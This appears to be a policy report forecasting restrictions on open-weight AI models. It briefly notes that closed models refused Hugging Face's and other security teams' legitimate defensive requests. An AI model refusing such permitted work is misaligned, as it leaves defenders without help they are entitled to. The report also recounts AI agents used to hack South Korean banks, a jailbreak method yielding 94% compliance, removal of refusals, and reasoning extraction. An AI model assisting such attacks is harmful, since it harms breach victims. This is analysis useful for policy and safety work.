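In September 2025 Australia announced plans to ban nudification tools, and Britain did the same in December. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban to the EU's AI Act, with compliance due by 2 December. The ban covers systems meant for making child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safeguards against such images. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 punishes people who publish the images and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours, but doesn't ban the tools.

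Authorities first restricted the tools with the highest share of misuse, and left alone the general open models that many of those tools depend on. But the share of misuse was a poor predictor of when they would act. An app called DeepNude went on sale in June 2019, and its creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage. Imitators then operated for more than seven years before the EU's ban took effect, and their share of illicit use stayed much the same throughout. Grok seems to have changed the politics, because millions of people could see its images on a mainstream network.

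The EU's ban could still apply to open models through its rule on safeguards. Developers can build in refusals, but users can remove them, and regulators haven't settled which safeguards count as "reasonable" in that case. The ban applies to AI systems, so a developer who publishes only the weights could argue that the ban doesn't cover them.

### The South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The attacks were the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank accounted for about 65,000 of those affected.

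The security firm CrowdStrike traced attacks on South Korean banks to an internet address where the attacker had left files open to view. According to Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, the attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese open-source program that tests computer systems for weaknesses, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as its main model. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed Grok 4.6. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find buyers for the data. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, mentions only GLM and Grok running inside Claude Code, a tool that can also work with other companies' models, so Claude's role is uncertain.

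The attacker's identity is also uncertain. CrowdStrike found a résumé request that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, but said it could not definitively identify the attacker, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). The attacker had first entered a birth date that would make them 19.

It isn't clear that open weights mattered. The attacker may have paid for online access to DeepSeek's model instead of downloading it, and a hosting company could have cut off a paying customer. The choice of model doesn't show that open weights mattered either. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* place two versions of V4.1 Flash first and second by use, so a criminal who chose a model the way other users do would probably end up with it.

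The harm went beyond the stolen data. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Some of the drop may be the usual movement after the end of a quarter.

South Korean officials responded by looking at the banks' defences. A parliamentary committee voted to call in the chief executives of the five biggest commercial banks on 19 October to question them about security lapses. The financial regulator's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, said there was "no choice but to use AI" in defence, and that the government might relax rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside services, which would let banks use more AI. By contrast, the US House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee called the breaches "an early warning" in their November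 report on Chinese models.

### How dangerous recent models could be

Official tests show open models improving quickly at hacking. The most careful estimate, from the UK AI Security Institute, is that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting round refusals, one of the models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

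The House committees also cite a September 2026 finding by an American AI company that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete working attacks by itself. The company rated the model about level with Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The company competes with Zhipu, and the committees want restrictions, but the result is consistent with the British measurements.

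There is less evidence on biology, and it is mixed. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's closed model o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. About 5.2% of those with AI models completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models are now more than a year old.

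Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy of the model to be as harmful as possible. The copy did worse than o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of other open models.

The lack of catastrophic misuse so far is very weak evidence of safety, although Özcan and colleagues warn that it "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". By the reasoning applied earlier to DNA orders, 3.8 years without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 0.8 a year, with 95% confidence. Expected harm could therefore be high even if nearly all use is lawful.

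### Marginal risk

The main argument for leaving open models alone is about marginal risk, which compares two situations:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A criminal gains nothing from the release of an open model if a search engine or a closed model would give the same help. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked researchers to compare open models with what was already available and to account for existing defences. They found that most earlier misuse studies had not fully done this.

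But the argument was strongest when open models were far behind closed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with a search engine and 2% with a closed model that often refuses and whose provider sometimes bans attackers. A weak open model might give a 1.5% success rate, so the attacker would still use the closed one, and the release would add nothing. An open model as strong as the closed one, with its refusals removed, might give 5%, so its release would add three percentage points.

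The gap between open and closed models is now small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can complete software tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months, which would close the gap if these rates continued. Mozilla supports open software and presents this as good news.

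Marginal risk can also mislead regulators who judge one release at a time. If each new open model adds half a percentage point to an attacker's chances, ten of them add five points, although each increase seems small on its own. But comparing marginal risk also shows that banning a model is pointless when an equally capable one is already public.

Closed models are misused too, as Grok's images and the attack on 30 organisations showed. The comparison with open models therefore depends on how much refusals, monitoring and bans reduce misuse, which neither side has measured well.

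Safeguards that keep working after a model is released would weaken the case for restricting open models. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model trained on data with dangerous biology removed still lacked that knowledge after considerable retraining. Anthropic has also pointed to research on "modular" training as a possible way to make open models safer. Neither method stops an attacker from supplying the missing information in the prompt.

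### Defensive uses

Defenders also use open models, and estimates of marginal risk should include their gains. Hugging Face used one after July's break-in because closed models had refused its requests. Such refusals also cause trouble for other security teams, whose requests can look much like an attacker's.

A lag of four months can help too, because companies can use stronger closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with an open model. Companies may not do so in time, and the South Korean regulator admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Banks there have since begun using AI tools to test their own systems. Network separation rules restrict their use of outside AI services, but a bank could probably run an open model on its own machines without sending customer data outside.

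## Forecasting how long open AI models will stay permitted

The question of how long open models will stay permitted could be about a rule for the Pentagon, a rule for everyone or a decision in Beijing. One of these may happen within months and another may never happen, so each needs its own forecast.

### Five events

The five events below are worded so that a stranger could check afterwards whether they happened. They count from 5 December 2026. Proposals, threats and voluntary arrangements don't count.

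- Government use: a binding federal rule stops the Defense Department, or all civilian agencies, from using models by Chinese developers in general. A ban on one company is not enough.
- Hosting: a binding federal rule stops American companies from running Chinese open models for ordinary customers.
- Testing: federal law obliges developers to have any sufficiently capable model tested before they publish its weights.
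- General ban: federal law forbids anyone to publish the weights of general-purpose models above some level of capability, with no test that would let them through.
- Chinese stop: the Chinese authorities prevent the country's leading developers from publishing the weights of their best new models, whether by a rule, an order or the refusal of licences.

A ban on government use would barely affect ordinary American users. The hosting rule would affect most businesses that use Chinese models, and the general ban would affect everyone.

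### Starting from past closings

One way to get a starting probability is to ask how often such windows have closed before. This needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting probability. If *n* of those windows closed over a total of *T* years of exposure, then

hazard rate = *n* / *T*

chance of closing within *s* years = 1 − e<sup>−*ns*/*T*</sup>

*T* is the total length of all the windows, counting the years so far for those still open, and *n* is the number of windows that have closed.

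The ten windows scored against the checklist of predictors add up to 145.6 years, and five of them closed. The hazard rate is therefore 5 / 145.6, or 3.4% a year, which gives a 3.4% chance of closing within one year and 9.8% within three. Counting only the five closed windows, which total 32.9 years, would give a rate of 15% a year, more than four times as high.

Using this method requires assuming that the hazard is the same every year and that open models resemble the cases in the class. With only five closings, any true rate between about 1% and 8% a year would also be statistically consistent with the data.

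The estimate depends as much on the choice of cases as on the arithmetic. Three of the five closings (Napster, Tornado Cash and Apple's protected backups) each concerned a single product. Without them, two windows closed in 138.4 years, or 1.4% a year, which is the better starting point for forecasting a general ban.

The closest precedents for a rule against Chinese models are foreign suppliers that American officials had already called security risks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes the same comparison in its November report, citing Huawei and DJI. The time from the first official warning or restriction to a bar on ordinary sale or use was 10.1 years for Huawei, from the House intelligence committee's warning in 2012 until the FCC stopped authorising its new equipment. It was 8.4 years for DJI, 6.8 for Kaspersky and 5.1 for TikTok, though the government then put off enforcing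 the TikTok law. The four waits add up to 30.4 years, which gives a rate of 13% a year.

But people remember these companies because they ended up banned. In 2006 the State Department kept computers made by the Chinese company Lenovo off its classified networks, but Americans still buy them. Adding that one case, still open after 20.6 years, cuts the rate to 7.8%.

### Starting from the window's age

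The other way needs no reference class. A window that has lasted *t* years survives at least *s* more with probability

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised this reasoning in 1993. If someone observes the window at a random point in its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between zero and one. A window that has been open for *t* years will stay open for more than *s* further years only if that fraction is below *t* / (*t* + *s*), which has probability *t* / (*t* + *s*).

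The window is 3.8 years old if counted from the Llama leak in early 2023, so its chance of lasting another year is 3.8 / 4.8, or 79%. Counting from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 lowers that chance to 1.9 / 2.9, or about 66%.

| Starting point | Closings | Years | Closes within one year | Closes within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten windows from the checklist | 5 | 145.6 | 3.4% | 9.8% |
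| The same without single products | 2 | 138.4 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Five suspect foreign suppliers | 4 | 51.0 | 7.5% | 21% |
| Age, from early 2023 | none needed | 3.8 | 21% | 44% |
| Age, from January 2025 | none needed | 1.9 | 34% | 61% |

### Why the two methods disagree

The age formula gives the same answer as a forecaster who starts out thinking every hazard rate equally likely, however high, and then learns only that the window has survived *t* years. The forecaster's expected hazard rate is then 1/*t*, which for 3.8 years is 26% a year. This is equivalent to using a reference class with one closing in 3.8 years and ignoring everything known about drones, bitcoin and encryption.

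The windows in this report allow a rough check of the age formula. Eight were still open at 3.8 years: seven from the checklist table, plus commercial file-sharing software, whose window closed after 6.1 years. The formula gives each a 56% chance of lasting three more years, so we would expect four or five of the eight to do so, but seven did. If the formula were right and the windows were independent, seven or more would last that long about 7% of the time. The true chance is higher because the two drone windows are related, as are the two cryptocurrency windows. The formula probably underestimates how long well-known technologies stay permitted, although a list of well-known technologies may leave out some that authorities stopped early.

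There is also a bias in the opposite direction. People mostly ask how long forbearance will last when it seems to be under threat, so they don't ask at a random time. For example, interest in open models surged in July 2026 because officials were threatening sanctions.

For American rules, the past closings are the better starting point, and the age formula is closer to an upper limit. The Chinese stop has no good reference class, and the 21% is about the only starting point available.

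### What the checklist changes

| Predictor | Open models in December 2026 | Effect on the window |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | customers of seven South Korean financial institutions; people in faked nudes | shortens it slightly |
| Organised losers | American developers whose models rivals distil | shortens it for Chinese models |
| Choke point | hosting companies and federal contracts, but not downloaded copies | shortens it for hosted use, lengthens it for private use |
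| Existing power | Commerce can restrict technology from foreign adversaries | shortens it for Chinese models, lengthens it for American ones |
| Rival supplier | the most capable open models are Chinese | shortens it for Chinese models, lengthens it for American ones |
| Defenders | more than 250 signatories to the industry's open letter | lengthens it |
| Draft | texts on government use; none for a general ban | shortens it for government use only |

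Chinese models on American servers can be restricted at a choke point under an existing power, and all four past windows with both features closed. This is the best reason to give the hosting rule a higher probability than its base rate. So far, though, the administration has been reluctant to use its powers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing. The Jerusalem Post described Trump as notably warm towards China when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November.

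The organised losers have also started to protect themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences against distillation that Anthropic announced in October. The company stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said extractable reasoning fell by 90% to 99%. David Sacks suggested that defences like these reduce the need for the government to step in, which would lengthen the time open models stay permitted.

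The more good American open models there are, the less Washington will want a general ban on open models. But restricting only Chinese models becomes easier, because Airbnb and other companies that use them could switch to American ones. The startup Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in early October, and Nvidia has put about $800 million into the company.

### What other people have forecast

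The most specific forecast came from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who studies and defends open models. In *6 months to live for open models*, published on 12 July, Lambert (2026) wrote that the most likely action was "to ban or indefinitely delay" open models meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected this "within the next 6 months", or by 12 January 2027. He reasoned that an open model would soon match Anthropic's Mythos and frighten officials, and that open models had no large company to speak for them.

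The first reason held up. By September an American developer rated Zhipu's newest open model about level with Mythos Preview. The second failed within two weeks, when Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter. By the end of July even Anthropic had publicly opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Lambert also expected the first measures to cover Chinese models and perhaps only government use, and Congress has since moved in that direction. Lambert wrote the forecast partly to rouse opposition, so it may have helped prevent the outcome it predicted.

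Betting sites add less than their precise numbers suggest. On 15 July, real-money bets on Polymarket implied a 17% chance of a federal ban on at least one open model by the end of 2026, according to Orrery's *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?*. The rules were broad, counting any formal act meant to end ordinary public access to a model, even if the act had not yet taken effect. With 5.5 months remaining, 17% corresponds to about 33% a year, similar to the gloomier age estimate. But people had traded only $261.55 on the question in total.

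A similar question about removing a major Chinese model from public access stood at 22% a week earlier, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*. Only $24.63 had been traded, so a few people could have set that price. The chance that the government would remove another major AI model of any kind was 44% on 4 July, three weeks after Anthropic had switched off two closed models, according to Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?*. The higher price makes sense because an American company can switch off a closed model.

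Struct's *deepseek banned in us before april* records a much busier market in early 2025, with 918 traders and $547,000 on whether the government would bar most Americans from DeepSeek's models by 31 March. The last trades implied a 0.1% chance. Another 534 people bet on the same ban by 30 June, according to Struct's *deepseek banned in us before july*. No such ban was in place by either date.

Forecasts on sites without money at stake have been milder. In a copy from October 2024, Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* gives a 25% chance that a new US law will regulate powerful open models more tightly than closed ones, or about 9% a year through 2027. Only ten people had taken part. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* shows that in May 2025, forecasters put the chance of new American export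 controls on chips, cloud computing or model weights that year at 55%. By December the figure had fallen to 10%. The administration had scrapped the previous controls in the meantime.

Mantic's *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight* reproduces a question that had a forecast probability of 37% in October 2025. The forecast covers only politicians' calls for a ban, which fall far short of a binding act.

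These forecasts are too few to judge any forecaster's accuracy, but the short-term ones tend to follow a burst of threats and predict a restriction within months, which then doesn't come in that time. In the House committees' own examples, restriction came eight to ten years after the warning.

Scott Alexander's August essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, forecasts what will trigger a ban instead of when it will happen. It predicts that governments will ban open models, but only after the first visible harm. Alexander thinks this will be early enough, because AI will make attackers somewhat more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. He acknowledges the main objection, that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves fast, so a large attack may come without a small one first.

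The South Korean bank breaches, which came weeks later, were an early test of this theory. Two months after the breaches, Washington had not restricted open models. The test was weak because the victims were foreign and it isn't clear that open weights mattered. But only one of the five past closings followed soon after a sudden harm, so it seems unwise to treat the link between the two as reliable.

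Policy analysts mostly expect something narrower than a ban. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of Brookings warns that an outright ban could run into the First Amendment, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security adds that the administration may fear harming startups. Both consider procurement rules more workable. Remler also has a policy preference, as his *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) argues against both a ban and inaction.

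### A range for each event

The ranges below are judgements that start from the formulas. Another forecaster could reasonably move any of them by half.

| Event | Within one year | Within three years | What would move it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use | 60–80% | 85–95% | the final text of the annual defence act |
| Hosting | 4–12% | 15–30% | a formal Commerce review of a Chinese model developer |
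| Testing | 3–9% | 15–30% | an end to the exemption for open models |
| General ban | 1–3% | 4–10% | a deadly attack traced to a downloaded model |
| Chinese stop | 10–20% | 30–50% | the first refusal of a licence to publish weights |

Restrictions on government use are the most likely because the Senate's defence bill already contains one, and Congress has passed a defence act every year since 1961, normally in December. Section 1651 of the bill would make the Pentagon prohibit models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from theirs. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would cover all federal agencies but lapses in January unless it passes first. Section 1651 may still be dropped in negotiations between the House and Senate, as a measure against Chinese biotechnology suppliers was in 2024 before Congress included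 it a year later. The Pentagon would also have to issue guidance before the ban bound anyone.

The range for a hosting rule centres on 7.5%, the figure drawn from the cases of suspect foreign suppliers. Hosting is a choke point and officials already have the power to act, which are reasons for a higher estimate. But none of those suppliers faced a ban within five years of the first warning, and officials began to act against Chinese AI developers only in 2025. If the administration adopts the milder disclosure duty it is considering, a hosting rule becomes less likely for a year or so and perhaps more likely later, once officials know who uses which models.

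The White House's voluntary review could develop into mandatory testing. It exempts American open-weight models, but Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that open models may face review later if their abilities jump, and that some in the industry consider skipping the supposedly voluntary test risky. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) already treats the arrangement as a form of licensing in its title. Because the government has not published the framework, outsiders might not learn that the exemption had ended until a developer delayed a release. The one-year figure remains low because the June order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

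The starting estimate for a general ban is 1.4% a year. The lack of a draft, the size of the opposition and the First Amendment are all reasons to lower it, but I wouldn't, because none of the past windows included an attack that killed many people. If the chance of such an attack, clearly traced to a downloaded model, is 2% in the coming year, and the chance that a ban follows within that year is 40% (both numbers are guesses), this route alone adds 0.8 percentage points. That addition grows as open models improve.

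The Chinese figure starts from the age formula's 21% and comes down a little for the next year, because open releases still serve Beijing. Webster says they put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They also let companies short of chips reach users they couldn't serve themselves. But Webster thinks the cyber threat could change Beijing's mind, and that threat may be growing. In July, American and British government testers found that top Chinese models still lagged significantly at hacking, but the finding about Zhipu's newer model came only two months later. China's draft export controls would also give officials the means to stop open releases, and Beijing may well adopt the final list within a year. Adopting it would not count as a stop if officials routinely granted the licences.

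If we take the midpoint of each range and treat the events as independent, the chance that at least one of the last four happens within a year is 1 − (0.92 × 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.85), or 28%. That is between the two age estimates, so much of the disagreement between the methods is about what counts as closing. The 28% agrees with those estimates partly because the Chinese figure relies on the age formula. The events aren't actually independent. If Beijing stopped open releases, for instance, Washington would have fewer new Chinese models to worry about and less reason to bar companies from hosting them.

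Lambert's forecast had 38 days left on 5 December. On these figures, the chance of a hosting rule, mandatory testing or a general ban in that time is about 2%.

### Common errors

The most common error is to give one date for every kind of restriction. The title of Lambert's essay, "Six months to live", suggests a single deadline, but the essay covers both a ban on strong open models and a measure limited to government use. The second is many times more likely than the first, so a forecaster who averages them will be wrong about both.

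Another mistake is to treat one country's rules as if they applied everywhere. An American ban would leave model files on servers in other countries, and if China stopped its developers from releasing open models, American and European developers could still publish theirs. The European Union has had binding duties for open models since August 2025 without closing any of them. A Berlin company that builds on Chinese weights is more exposed to a Chinese restriction than to an American one.

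The third mistake is to treat a partial restriction as the end of permission. If section 1651 becomes law, some news outlets will report that America has banned Chinese AI, although the measure covers only the Pentagon.

A partial curb can also reduce uses that it doesn't prohibit. Zhou thinks that companies which sell to the government or work in regulated industries may rely less on Chinese models. The FIREWALL Act would also exclude software built on those models, and a contractor might find it simpler to keep one version of its product than two. If a contractor therefore gave up Chinese models altogether, its window would in practice have closed, so a forecaster working for such a company should use the 60–80% for government use rather than the 4–12% for hosting.
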